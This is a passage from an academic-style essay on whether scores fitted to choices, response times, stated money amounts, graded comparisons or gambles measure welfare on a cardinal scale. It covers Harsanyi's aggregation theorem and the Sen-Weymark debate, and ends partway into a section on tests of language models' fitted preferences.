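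Noise can also vary between pairs because some comparisons are harder than others. Comparing two meals, for example, is easier than comparing a promotion with a reconciliation between friends. Suppose the meals differ by 1 in value with $s=0.5$, while the promotion and the reconciliation differ by 2 with $s=2$. The choice rates are then 88% and 73%, so a model that sets $s=1$ everywhere assigns the meals a gap of 2 and the other pair a gap of 1, getting both the sizes and the order of the gaps wrong.

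Alós-Ferrer and colleagues go further and show that if the noise may take any shape that averages zero, choice rates do not even reveal which of two options a person prefers. In their example, someone whose taste for risk varies from one occasion to the next chooses between \$1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of \$20. This person chooses the certain dollar 60% of the time, but strongly prefers the gamble the rest of the time, so the gamble's utility averaged over all occasions is 0.05 higher than the dollar's. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the dollar. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also cite a 2000 study of choices between gambles by David Buschena and David Zilberman, in which assuming equal noise for every pair favored rivals to expected utility theory, and letting the noise vary removed the rivals' advantage.

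Most training sets do not show choice frequencies because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, they typically record one win or loss per pair. A network can estimate a frequency by pooling similar pairs, but that frequency describes the whole group of pairs it treats as alike. When several people judge the same pair, as in ETHICS, their disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than one person's uncertainty.

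Choice rates are therefore reasonable evidence of strength of preference only when one person repeatedly makes comparisons of similar difficulty and no option is chosen nearly every time. A catalogue of scenarios ranging from sour apples to cancer is far from meeting these conditions.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster between options that differ more in utility, so response times may reveal how strongly they prefer one option, which the choice alone does not. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity in place of assumptions about noise. In their model, the response time on each occasion falls as the momentary difference in utility grows, and the same function relates the two for every pair of options.

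Suppose somebody chooses $x$ over $y$ more than half the time. They could still prefer $y$ only if $y$ wins rarely but by large margins, and then the choices of $y$ would be fast. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, whatever the shape of the noise, the person does prefer $x$ if the choices made within every time limit favor $x$. In the gamble example, most choices go to the certain dollar but the fastest all go to the gamble, so the test is inconclusive and doesn't lead us to conclude wrongly that the person prefers the dollar.

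If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank the sizes of gaps. Let $v$ be the average gap and $p$ the probability of choosing the better option. By symmetry, the momentary difference exceeds $2v$ as often as it falls below zero, which is a fraction $1-p$ of the time. The choices made when it exceeds $2v$ are the fastest choices of the better option, and they make up a share $(1-p)/p$ of all choices of that option. The response time at that percentile therefore corresponds to a difference of $2v$, so a shorter time means a larger gap. The percentile is the 25th for a pair with a choice rate of 80% and the 67th for a pair at 60%. Mean or median response times cannot be used instead.

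Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use these percentiles to predict unobserved choices. With enough options, the method's ranking of gaps could also produce a cardinal scale, without the assumption that noise is equal for every pair.

Machine learning researchers have mostly used a more specific model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses drift-diffusion, in which evidence starts at zero, drifts at a rate equal to the gap between the two options, and jitters at random until it reaches $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. The average endpoint is $P-\tfrac12$, and it must equal the drift multiplied by the average time $\bar T$. The gap is therefore

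$$u(a)-u(b)=\frac{P(a,b)-\tfrac12}{\bar T}.$$

The choice rates in this model are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model with $s=1$, but the times carry extra information when the gap is large:

| Gap | Choice rate | Average time (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.071 |
| 14 | 99.9999% | 0.036 |

As the gap grows from 7 to 14, the choice rate barely changes while the response time halves. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that response times complement choices when preferences are strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to neural-network reward models, with a loss designed so that small errors in modeling the times do not bias the learned rewards.

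Real response times also include reading time, and some people are slower than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by using only the order of the times within a group, such as one annotator's responses. The method ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest and fits scores whose gaps follow that ranking. On synthetic data with simulated times, it matched a Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. The language-model test used agreement between annotators as the signal of strength, and the control tasks used simulated returns, so none of the three tests used human response times.

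Kaufmann and colleagues also propose the Pearson distance correlation, which takes many pairs of items and correlates the true distances between them with the predicted distances. It does not depend on the scale's zero point or unit, and a value of 1 means the predicted spacing is perfect. Pairwise accuracy cannot replace this measure. If estimator A from the earlier example is taken as the truth, estimator B has perfect pairwise accuracy but a distance correlation of 0.60. The drawback is that the measure requires true distances, which human data do not include.

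Response times do not solve the problem of the spelling mistake. People spot a misspelled word at once, while dangerous medical advice may take some thought to recognize. A method that equates speed with strength would then rank the spelling correction as more important. It would also treat the preference for the free coffee as strong, because choosing it takes no deliberation.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

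Whitfill and Slocum ask for the strength of preference directly, in money. They first prove that knowing which answers someone prefers is not enough to choose the right model for them. Suppose two language models differ on only two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them, so choosing between the models means trading a better answer to one prompt for a worse answer to the other. Two developers agree about which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparisons of answers are identical, so any training method that uses only those comparisons must give both developers the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them however many comparisons they supply.

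This is the same problem as the choice between policies 1 and 2, with prompts in place of people. The theorem covers error-free comparisons between answers to the same prompt. It does not settle whether choice frequencies could supply the missing weights, so Whitfill and Slocum argue separately against the Bradley-Terry model.

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected judgments on more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses. For each pair, the labeler chose the better response and stated the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the other. For some pairs, labelers instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Nobody paid the stated amounts, but Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economics for the claim that the amounts people state and the amounts they really pay do not differ greatly. Labelers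 reported that stating an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per pair.

Some of the amounts look sensible. One labeler valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures at 6.34 after rescaling, while a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13. Agreement between labelers was modest, at about 67% on a small separate set.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the order of the responses and another on the stated amounts. On held-out pairs, the second had 55.92% lower squared error in predicting the amounts. Training on the amounts would not have helped if they were pure noise, and would have helped little if order plus the Bradley-Terry model already captured strength of preference. However, the comparison favors the model trained on the quantity being predicted, and squared error depends on units as well as spacing.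 They reduced the effect of units by matching the overall spread of the amounts to that of Bradley-Terry scores, but a measure that ignores units would have been a better test.

They also observe that the stated amounts are more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails, and count this against Bradley-Terry. This is weaker evidence, because the model describes the noise around each pair's gap, whereas the distribution of amounts across a dataset also depends on which pairs it includes.

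The training experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a chatbot to favor the preferred responses without training a separate reward model. The alternative, called cardinal DPO, fits the chatbot's implied score gaps to the stated amounts.

In the simplest and most informative experiment, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so that they could also say which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. In this experiment, the amounts predicted how people made an actual trade-off, as they must for a utilitarian sum.

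A second experiment took exact score gaps from an existing reward model and used them as labels. Cardinal DPO reached 50% higher average reward, but those labels contained no human error, so the result says little about whether people can report strengths. The third used the human data to train a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Order only (DPO) | Stated amounts (cardinal DPO) |
|---|---|---|
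| Favors the labeler's preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since the gains are on important pairs and the losses on stylistic ones. But the effects are small, and the unweighted figures are close to chance. The advantage on the measure weighted by stated amount also varied, from 3.9 to 28.4 percentage points, across three strengths of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.

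Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, training on stated amounts always selects the best model. The proof assumes utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth \$5 is worth exactly five improvements of \$1. This is a fair approximation for small amounts spent on chatbot answers, but not for welfare. Suppose a person's utility from money grows with the logarithm of their wealth, and they have \$10,000. They would pay up to \$3,935 for a gain of 0.5 units of utility and \$6,321 for a gain of 1 unit, which is only 1.6 times as much for twice the gain. Somebody with \$100,000 and the same tastes would pay ten times as much for each. Adding the amounts across these two people would therefore give the richer person's gains ten times the weight.

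The other assumption concerns rescaling. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, citing their theorem that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive constant changes none of that person's preferences. The theorem is correct for one person, but dividing different labelers' amounts by different numbers also changes how much their judgments count relative to one another. If labelers see similar mixes of prompts and only use dollars differently, the adjustment is sensible. If one labeler handles medical questions and another handles punctuation, it makes the typical punctuation fix count as much as the typical medical one. Whitfill and Slocum describe the target as a single developer's preferences and set aside the problem of weighing people against each other, but that problem can't be set aside when estimating welfare.

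### Ratings and graded comparisons

Numerical ratings avoid money, but adding them up as welfare requires that equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences in welfare. Nothing about a scale from 1 to 10 makes people use it that way. Someone who rates a sour apple 4 and a cancer diagnosis 1 has only two whole numbers left for everything in between. To put many misfortunes in order, that person has to let some gaps between ratings misrepresent how much worse one misfortune is than another.

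Graded comparisons, which use labels such as "significantly better" and "slightly better", are a compromise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model on them so that the gap between two scores reflects the stated degree of preference as well as its direction. It uses ordinal regression, which treats labels as ordered categories without fixing in advance how far apart they are. In the usual version, a label depends on which interval a noisy score difference falls into, and the boundaries are learned during training.

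This helps with the spelling mistake, because a person can be certain that two corrections are both improvements and still call one slight and the other significant. But the labels are coarse enough that a much better answer and one that saves a life can both fall in the top category, so the distance between them again has to come from the model's noise distribution.

### Judging which improvement is larger

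A finer method is to ask people to compare two improvements. A single judgment about whether the step from $y$ to $z$ is larger than the step from $w$ to $x$ would settle the earlier choice between policies 1 and 2.

Comparisons of differences in utility can determine an entire cardinal scale. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proved this in the 1950s in *An axiomatization of utility based on the notion of utility differences*, which gives axioms under which such comparisons measure utility uniquely up to a linear transformation. *On the notion of measurable utility* (Caldini, 2023) traces equivalent definitions to Ragnar Frisch in 1926 and Lloyd Shapley in 1975.

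The construction resembles the one for choice rates. A person finds a situation $m$ such that the step from $w$ to $m$ is as large as the step from $m$ to $z$. If $w$ has score 0 and $z$ has score 1, then $m$ has score ½, and repeating the procedure on each half gives situations with scores ¼ and ¾. The judgments must also be consistent when steps are combined. If the improvement from $a$ to $b$ is larger than the one from $a'$ to $b'$, and the improvement from $b$ to $c$ is larger than the one from $b'$ to $c'$, then the improvement from $a$ to $c$ must be larger than the one from $a'$ to $c'$.

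Mathematically, this is close to Debreu's result. Suppes restated the axioms in terms of choice probabilities, and Davidson and Marschak proved that, when the options are rich enough, choice rates that meet the quadruple condition satisfy the restated axioms. In practice, the two differ greatly. This approach still works when choices are certain, because a person can judge that a fortune is a bigger improvement than a cent without ever wavering about either.

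Ordinalist economists would object that such judgments have no connection to choice, and that people can say anything about the size of an improvement without consequence. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) attribute to Suppes a position between the two camps, on which utility represents differences in preference but remains tied to choices. One way to connect the two is to offer a choice between improvements. Suppose somebody expects one day like $w$ and another like $y$, and can upgrade either the first to $x$ or the second to $z$. If value adds across days, the choice reveals which improvement is larger.

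The swap also helps check whether people are judging ratios when they compare improvements. Someone could regard shortening a headache from two hours to one as just as big an improvement as shortening one from twenty hours to ten, since each is halved. Such judgments can satisfy every axiom, and the resulting scale would be the logarithm of the hours of pain. But if the person expects both headaches and can halve only one, they will presumably halve the longer one, because that spares them nine more hours of pain.

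## Whether preferences over gambles measure welfare

Choices between gambles give some of the information about gaps that a ranking of the situations $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ leaves out. Suppose someone can have either a coin flip between $w$ and $z$ or a coin flip between $x$ and $y$. If they value a gamble at the average score of its outcomes, they will take the first flip exactly when $u(w)+u(z)$ exceeds $u(x)+u(y)$, which is also when policy 1 has the larger total.

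Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over gambles are consistent enough behaves as if they valued each gamble by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores, and that these scores are cardinal. The theorem would apply better to scores trained on gambles than to the ETHICS scores, but economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether such scores measure welfare.

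### The axioms and the standard gamble

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has several equivalent sets of axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use four:

- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
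- **Independence:** mixing the same chance of some further prospect into both $A$ and $B$ leaves the better of the two still better.
- **Continuity:** if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, then some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is better than $B$, and some other gamble between them is worse than $B$.

A gamble whose prizes are further gambles must also count as equivalent to the single gamble with the same overall chances. If a ranking of prospects meets these conditions, there is a utility function $u$ such that prospect $p$ is at least as good as prospect $q$ exactly when

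$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s)\;\ge\;\sum_s q(s)\,u(s).$$

Any other function that represents the ranking through averages in this way is a positive affine transformation of $u$.

The standard gamble is a procedure for measuring utilities. It assigns $u(w)=0$ to the worst situation $w$ and $u(z)=1$ to the best situation $z$. The experimenter then offers the person a choice between $x$ for certain and a gamble that gives $z$ with probability $p$ and $w$ otherwise, and varies $p$ until the person is indifferent. The utility $u(x)$ is the value of $p$ at that point.

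Suppose the person is indifferent between $x$ and a gamble with a 20% chance of $z$, and between $y$ and a gamble with a 40% chance of $z$. The axioms allow equally good prospects to replace each other, so a coin flip between $x$ and $y$ is as good as a coin flip between the two matching gambles. That second flip gives $z$ with an overall probability of $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.4=0.3$. The flip between $x$ and $y$ therefore has a utility of 0.3, the average of 0.2 and 0.4, and the averaging rule follows from the arithmetic of probabilities.

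The four utilities, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, are estimator A's scores divided by 5, and with them policy 1 wins by 1 to 0.6. If the person had been indifferent at 67% and 83%, the utilities would have matched estimator B's scores, and policy 2 would have won by 1.5 to 1.

The scale also extends beyond its endpoints. If the person is indifferent between $z$ for certain and an 80% chance of something better, with $w$ otherwise, the better outcome has a utility of $1/0.8=1.25$. If they are indifferent between $w$ for certain and a 20% chance of $z$, with something worse than $w$ otherwise, the worse outcome has a utility of −0.25, because $0.2\times1+0.8\times(-0.25)=0$. Choosing different endpoints changes only the scale's zero and unit.

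### Training an estimator on gambles

For an estimator's scores to earn this status, its training data would need to include gambles over situations, with stated probabilities. The ETHICS loss could stay as it is, with each option's score computed as the average over its outcomes:

$$U(\text{gamble})=\sum_k p_k\,U(s_k).$$

The model's designers would have to build in this averaging. A network that treated "a 50% chance of" as ordinary text could give the gambles any scores that put them in the right order. It could replace scores of 0.3 and 0.5 with their squares, 0.09 and 0.25, and fit the choice between the two coin flips equally well.

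With the averaging in place, even error-free judgments constrain the gaps. Someone who prefers $x$ to a 10% chance of $z$, but prefers a 30% chance of $z$ to $x$, puts the utility of $x$ between 0.1 and 0.3. This rules out estimator B, which puts it at 0.67. Seven questions, each halving the remaining interval, would locate $x$ to within 0.01. Training could still lower the loss forever by stretching the scores, but that is harmless here because it changes the unit and leaves $x$ at the same fraction of the distance from $w$ to $z$.

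Gambles are hard to judge when the outcomes differ greatly in severity. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small enough chance of cancer to avoid eating a sour apple, but few people could say whether that chance is one in a million or one in a billion. Designers could instead compare outcomes in stages. If a sour apple is a hundredth as bad as a ruined day, and a ruined day is a thousandth as bad as cancer, then a sour apple is one hundred-thousandth as bad as cancer, though errors at each stage would multiply.

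People also violate the axioms. In a version of an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer \$1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second choice differs from the first only in replacing an 89% chance of \$1 million with an 89% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both, and no utility function fits the two answers. Misjudged probabilities have a quieter effect. If someone treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%, the standard gamble will give a utility of 0.5 to a situation that should get 0.4. (Researchers can run a similar check on language models, by comparing their choices among lotteries with utilities fitted to sure outcomes.)

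Most philosophers who base welfare on preferences have a broader version of this worry. John Broome notes in *Modern utilitarianism* that they usually appeal to the preferences a person would have if rational and well informed, because actual preferences can be hasty or mistaken. An estimator trained on raw choices between gambles would learn those mistakes. If workers answered on behalf of a typical American, as in ETHICS, the scores would also include the workers' opinion of how cautious that person should be.

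### Two senses of measurable utility

Even flawless data on gambles might produce a scale that does not measure welfare. Suppose we already have a welfare scale, and someone is indifferent between 25 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. If we assign a utility of 0 to 0 units and 1 to 100 units, the standard gamble gives 25 units a utility of 0.5. The first 25 units therefore raise utility as much as the next 75. One function that fits is $u=\sqrt{\text{welfare}}/10$.

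Adding these utilities can give a different answer from adding welfare. Suppose one option gives Ann 100 units of welfare and Ben none, and another gives each of them 30. The first option has the higher total welfare (100 versus 60), but the second has the higher total utility (1.10 versus 1).

Daniel Ellsberg distinguished the two quantities in a 1954 article, "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'". In the classic sense, utility was an amount of satisfaction, which economists supposed a person could compare with other amounts without thinking about risk. Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 theory of gambling started from utility in this sense. He first proposed that an extra sum of money adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, and then valued gambles by their average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started from preferences over gambles and constructed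 numbers that predict them.

The two quantities are easy to confuse because they share a name, both are cardinal, and both rise when a person gets something they prefer. But the procedures for measuring them differ, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the results will agree. Someone might turn down a fair bet because additional money does less and less for them, or because they dislike exposing their welfare to risk. The standard gamble can't distinguish these reasons, since both appear as the same curve.

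### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi nevertheless argued that utilities of this kind are the right things to add. By the time he wrote *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), economists had largely given up on treating social welfare as a sum, and Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with whatever function of social conditions a person's ethics recommends. Harsanyi showed that a few modest-looking premises leave much less freedom in choosing that function.

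Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following Broome, state the premises in terms of what is better for people, where Harsanyi used preferences:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
2. The overall ranking of prospects, from a moral point of view, satisfies them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

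The third premise is called ex ante Pareto because it applies to prospects before anyone knows how they will turn out. The premises together imply that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

A case with two people shows where the addition comes from. Ann and Ben each have a utility scale that runs from 0, their worst outcome, to 1, their best. Ann might get a job with a utility of 0.6 for her, and Ben a house with a utility of 0.5 for him. The overall scale runs from 0, when both get their worst outcome, to 1, when both get their best.

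Consider two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann the job and Ben the house, and tails gives both their worst outcome. In the second, heads gives Ann the job and Ben his worst outcome, while tails gives Ben the house and Ann her worst. Either way, Ann has an even chance of the job and Ben has an even chance of the house. The flips are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Because the overall scale also averages over chances,

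$$\tfrac12 V(\text{job},\text{house})+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac12 V(\text{job},\text{worst})+\tfrac12 V(\text{worst},\text{house}).$$

Doubling both sides shows that the value of the job and the house together is the sum of their values separately.

We can then find the job's value from Ann's own scale. For her, the job is as good as a 60% chance of her best outcome, so if Ben gets his worst outcome either way, the job is also as good overall as that chance. Suppose giving Ann her best outcome and Ben his worst has an overall value of 0.7, and the reverse has a value of 0.3. The job then contributes $0.6\times0.7=0.42$ and the house $0.5\times0.3=0.15$, for a total of 0.57.

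This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi relied on that assumption without stating it. Other proofs avoid it, but then the weights are not always unique.

Critics have questioned the premises. Someone who values equality may prefer the first coin flip, in which Ann and Ben do well or badly together, to the second, which always leaves one of them with the worst outcome. This preference violates ex ante Pareto, since neither flip is better for anyone. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying independence to the overall ranking. If giving an indivisible prize to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann, though many people think the toss is fairer.

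### Why the weights stay open

The weights 0.7 and 0.3 came from a moral judgment about whose best outcome matters more, and they could not have come from either person's preferences over gambles. The theorem is also consistent with the reversed weights, which would change the overall value of the job and the house from 0.57 to 0.53. More seriously, if only one person can have their best outcome, the original weights favor Ann and the reversed weights favor Ben.

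The sum can be written without explicit weights, but the weights are then built into the utilities. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 0.7 and all of Ben's by 0.3 turns the weighted sum into a plain one without changing either person's preferences over gambles. John Weymark's 1991 chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* therefore describes Harsanyi's results as axiomatizations of "weighted utilitarian" rules. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), Hilary Greaves accepts this criticism, though she defends Harsanyi on other points.

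Harsanyi thought the theorem was still relevant to comparisons between people. A rational gambler acts as if they assigned probabilities to events, even with too little evidence to justify any particular numbers. In the same way, he argued, anyone who satisfies the premises must act as if they compared one person's utility with another's. This is true, but it does not determine which comparison to make.

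One way to fix the weights is to bring in comparisons of welfare levels from elsewhere. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who is at which level of welfare, they are equally good. Suppose that in one outcome Ann is at level $a$ and Ben at level $b$, and that in another they trade places. Equal goodness requires

$$u_{\text{Ann}}(a)+u_{\text{Ben}}(b)=u_{\text{Ann}}(b)+u_{\text{Ben}}(a),$$

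so moving from $a$ to $b$ changes Ann's utility by exactly as much as Ben's. The two people's utilities then share a unit. But somebody first has to determine when Ann and Ben are at the same level, which their separate choices between gambles do not show. (Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism, about an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone, also needs comparisons between lives.)

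Personal estimators trained on gambles would therefore still need weights before anyone could add their scores. A pooled estimator uses the same utility function for everyone, which fixes the weights by assumption.

### Sen and Weymark's objection

The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi would not have established utilitarianism even if all the premises were true and the weights were somehow known. Utilitarians want to add welfare, but the theorem adds the numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction produces. Sen called these numbers V-values and did not think we must use them whenever we talk about welfare.

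Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, later stated the objection formally and traced it to the claim that von Neumann-Morgenstern theory is ordinal, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion requires cardinal utility. The theorem gives a scale that is cardinal only among functions that represent the ranking of gambles through averages. The ranking itself is just an order, and if 0.3 and 0.5 represent it, their squares, 0.09 and 0.25, do so just as faithfully. Averages are more convenient, but that is not a reason to think that they track amounts of welfare.

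If utility is the square root of welfare, then the overall ranking that Harsanyi derives adds up square roots of welfare. This is prioritarianism, because a unit of welfare adds more to the sum when it goes to someone worse off. Giving Ann and Ben five units each produces a sum of 4.47, while giving all ten to one of them produces 3.16, although total welfare is the same. So the theorem supports utilitarianism if utility is linear in welfare, and otherwise it supports a rival view.

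Harsanyi replied that if Sen agreed that policy should maximize a weighted sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This doesn't answer Sen, whose question was whether the sum is a sum of welfare. But it does have some force for anyone deciding what to add up, as a variation on the earlier example shows.

Suppose Ann and Ben both have the square-root utility function. One policy gives each of them 30 units of welfare for certain. Another tosses a coin and gives 100 units to the winner and none to the loser. Each of them is better off with the certain 30, which has a utility of 0.55 against 0.5 for the toss. But total welfare is 60 under the first policy and always 100 under the second, so someone who adds welfare must choose the toss, even though it is the worse prospect for both people. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's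 premises must add the gamble-based utilities, whether or not they measure welfare. Someone who insists on adding welfare in this example must reject one of those premises or deny that the certain 30 is the better prospect for each person.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that, even if Sen is right, the theorem ties the correct attitude to risk within a life to the correct attitude to inequality between lives. Risk neutrality about welfare goes with utilitarianism, and risk aversion with prioritarianism.

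### Broome's defense of Bernoulli's hypothesis

The missing link between utility and welfare is what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as great. If the hypothesis is true, expected welfare ranks prospects, so by the uniqueness part of the theorem welfare must be a positive affine transformation of utility. Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities is then a weighted sum of welfare.

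The hypothesis implies that an even chance of 0 or 100 units of good is exactly as good for a person as 50 units for certain, and better than 49. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome grants that this looks implausible. He defends the hypothesis by asking what could make one difference in a person's good larger than another. We have a reasonably clear idea of one life being better than another, but a much less clear idea of how much better. Weighing possible gains against possible losses gives "how much better" a meaning. When an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple for certain, the possible gain from apple to banana offsets the possible loss from apple to coconut. Broome compares this to a pair of scales on which a banana and a coconut balance two apples. We can then define two differences as equally large when they balance in this way.

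If we adopt that meaning, and a person is indifferent between "25 units" for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100, then the certain outcome is worth 50 units and we mislabeled it. The person's indifference therefore doesn't show an aversion to risking welfare.

Broome's defense requires that no independent fact about the sizes of these differences conflicts with how they balance in gambles. It also requires that the same numbers apply wherever we weigh one good against another. Under the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, the numbers that determine how much a gain counts between chances also determine, apart from the weights, how much it counts between people. This extension to people depends on those premises, and an egalitarian who rejects ex ante Pareto has no reason to accept it. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) extends the approach to weighing between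 times in one life.

In his 2005 article Weymark concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen overlooked, but denies that this feature gives utilitarianism the normative support it needs. Broome himself writes in *Modern utilitarianism* that it remains controversial whether utility measures a person's wellbeing, and that the fact that utility can be observed in choices seems irrelevant to the question.

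Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for neutrality about risking welfare. Under Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, everyone has essentially the same utility function of welfare, so the correct attitude to risking welfare must be the same for everybody. Neutrality stands out as the shared attitude because it favors neither caution nor daring. The argument is not compelling, since Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves call the forced agreement incredible, and a reader could equally take that agreement as a reason to doubt a premise.

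### Whether "welfare" had a scale before decision theory

Greaves argues that Sen and Weymark's objection presupposes a definite scale of welfare that utility could differ from, and that such a scale may not exist. She compares welfare to the size of cubic boxes that a team is moving. Everyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary talk about size does not settle which. A box with twice the side length has four times the face area and eight times the volume.

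On her account, the early utilitarians' use of "well-being" was similar. They could say which lives were better, but their usage did not determine a unique scale of differences. Harsanyi chose one of the meanings that "well-being" already allowed, much as a physicist gives an old word such as "mass" a sharper definition. He then showed that, with this meaning, (weighted) utilitarianism follows from his premises. She considers the rest of the dispute a minor disagreement about words.

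This reply works only if earlier usage of "well-being" allowed the gamble-based scale as one of its meanings and no other scale is uniquely correct. The critics would be right if the word had always referred to some other cardinal quantity. If it had referred only to an order, Harsanyi's definition would revise the word's meaning rather than make it more precise.

Greaves compares the gamble-based scale with rival scales. A hedonist, who identifies welfare with happiness, might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or use whatever physical quantity in the brain turns out to underlie happiness. Either scale might be more natural, in that it matches a real division in the world. But one part of the range could contain many more distinguishable levels than another, even if people would judge the differences to be about equally important. The gamble-based scale comes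 from judgments about which prospects are better for someone, so it has at least some connection to importance. Greaves calls her discussion somewhat inconclusive, which seems fair.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list further rivals, two of which health economists use. In a time trade-off, a state is worth $1/n$ if $n$ years in it are as good as one year in good health. Someone might regard two years with a bad knee as equal to one healthy year, which gives the knee a score of 0.5. The same person might refuse any operation to fix it that carried more than a 10% risk of death, which gives it 0.9 on the standard gamble. Neither figure is automatically the welfare score, because the time trade-off assumes that good adds up evenly over the years. The other method, the person trade-off, is based on how many people in one state would balance one person in another. It cannot help defend the utilitarian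 sum, because it assumes that welfare adds across people.

The most serious alternative to using gambles is to compare improvements directly, an approach that Suppes and Winet axiomatized. It needs no assumption about risk, time or addition across people. People seem to understand someone who says that going from 25 to 100 would be a much bigger improvement than going from 0 to 25, but that they still would not risk the 25 to get it. Greaves could answer that "bigger" is indeterminate in that sentence too. Her answer would be less convincing if people's judgments about improvements were consistent with one another and differed systematically from their preferences over gambles.

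Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, defend adding these utilities without taking a position on what welfare is. They argue from the requirement that people's utilities share a common unit, and make no claim about what anyone feels.

The designers of an estimator could put both kinds of question to the same person. Suppose the person says that an even chance of $w$ or $z$ is as good for them as an even chance of $x$ or $y$. The designers could then ask whether the step from $w$ to $x$ is as large as the step from $y$ to $z$. If the answers agree, the two methods give the same scale. If they disagree, ex ante Pareto is a reason to use the scale from gambles, because adding scores from the other scale will sometimes lead to choosing a policy that is a worse prospect for everyone it affects.

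## Tests of the magnitudes fitted to language models' choices

Researchers can cheaply collect thousands of comparisons from a language model and repeat each one as often as they like, so it is practical to check whether the sizes of scores fitted to its choices are meaningful or only their order. The scores discussed here measure what a language model favors or, in one case, how well an interaction goes for the model, but most of the checks would also work on a human welfare estimator.

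One way to sort the results is by whether they would still hold if every score were cubed. Cubing keeps the scores in the same order, even when some are negative, but changes the gaps between them. A result that would still hold needs only an ordinal scale.

### Lotteries as a check on spacing

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer, so the scores are meant to capture the model's own values, whoever the outcome affects. They presented each pair in both orders, usually repeating each prompt ten times, and fitted a Thurstone model that gives each outcome its own average score and noise level.

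With noise that varies by outcome, the model can fit some of these patterns but not others. The traveler reliably picks Rome with a free coffee over plain Rome, but is torn between Paris and either Rome trip. The model can fit those choices by making Paris very noisy. If the same pattern also holds with the cities swapped, no noise levels fit both sets of choices.

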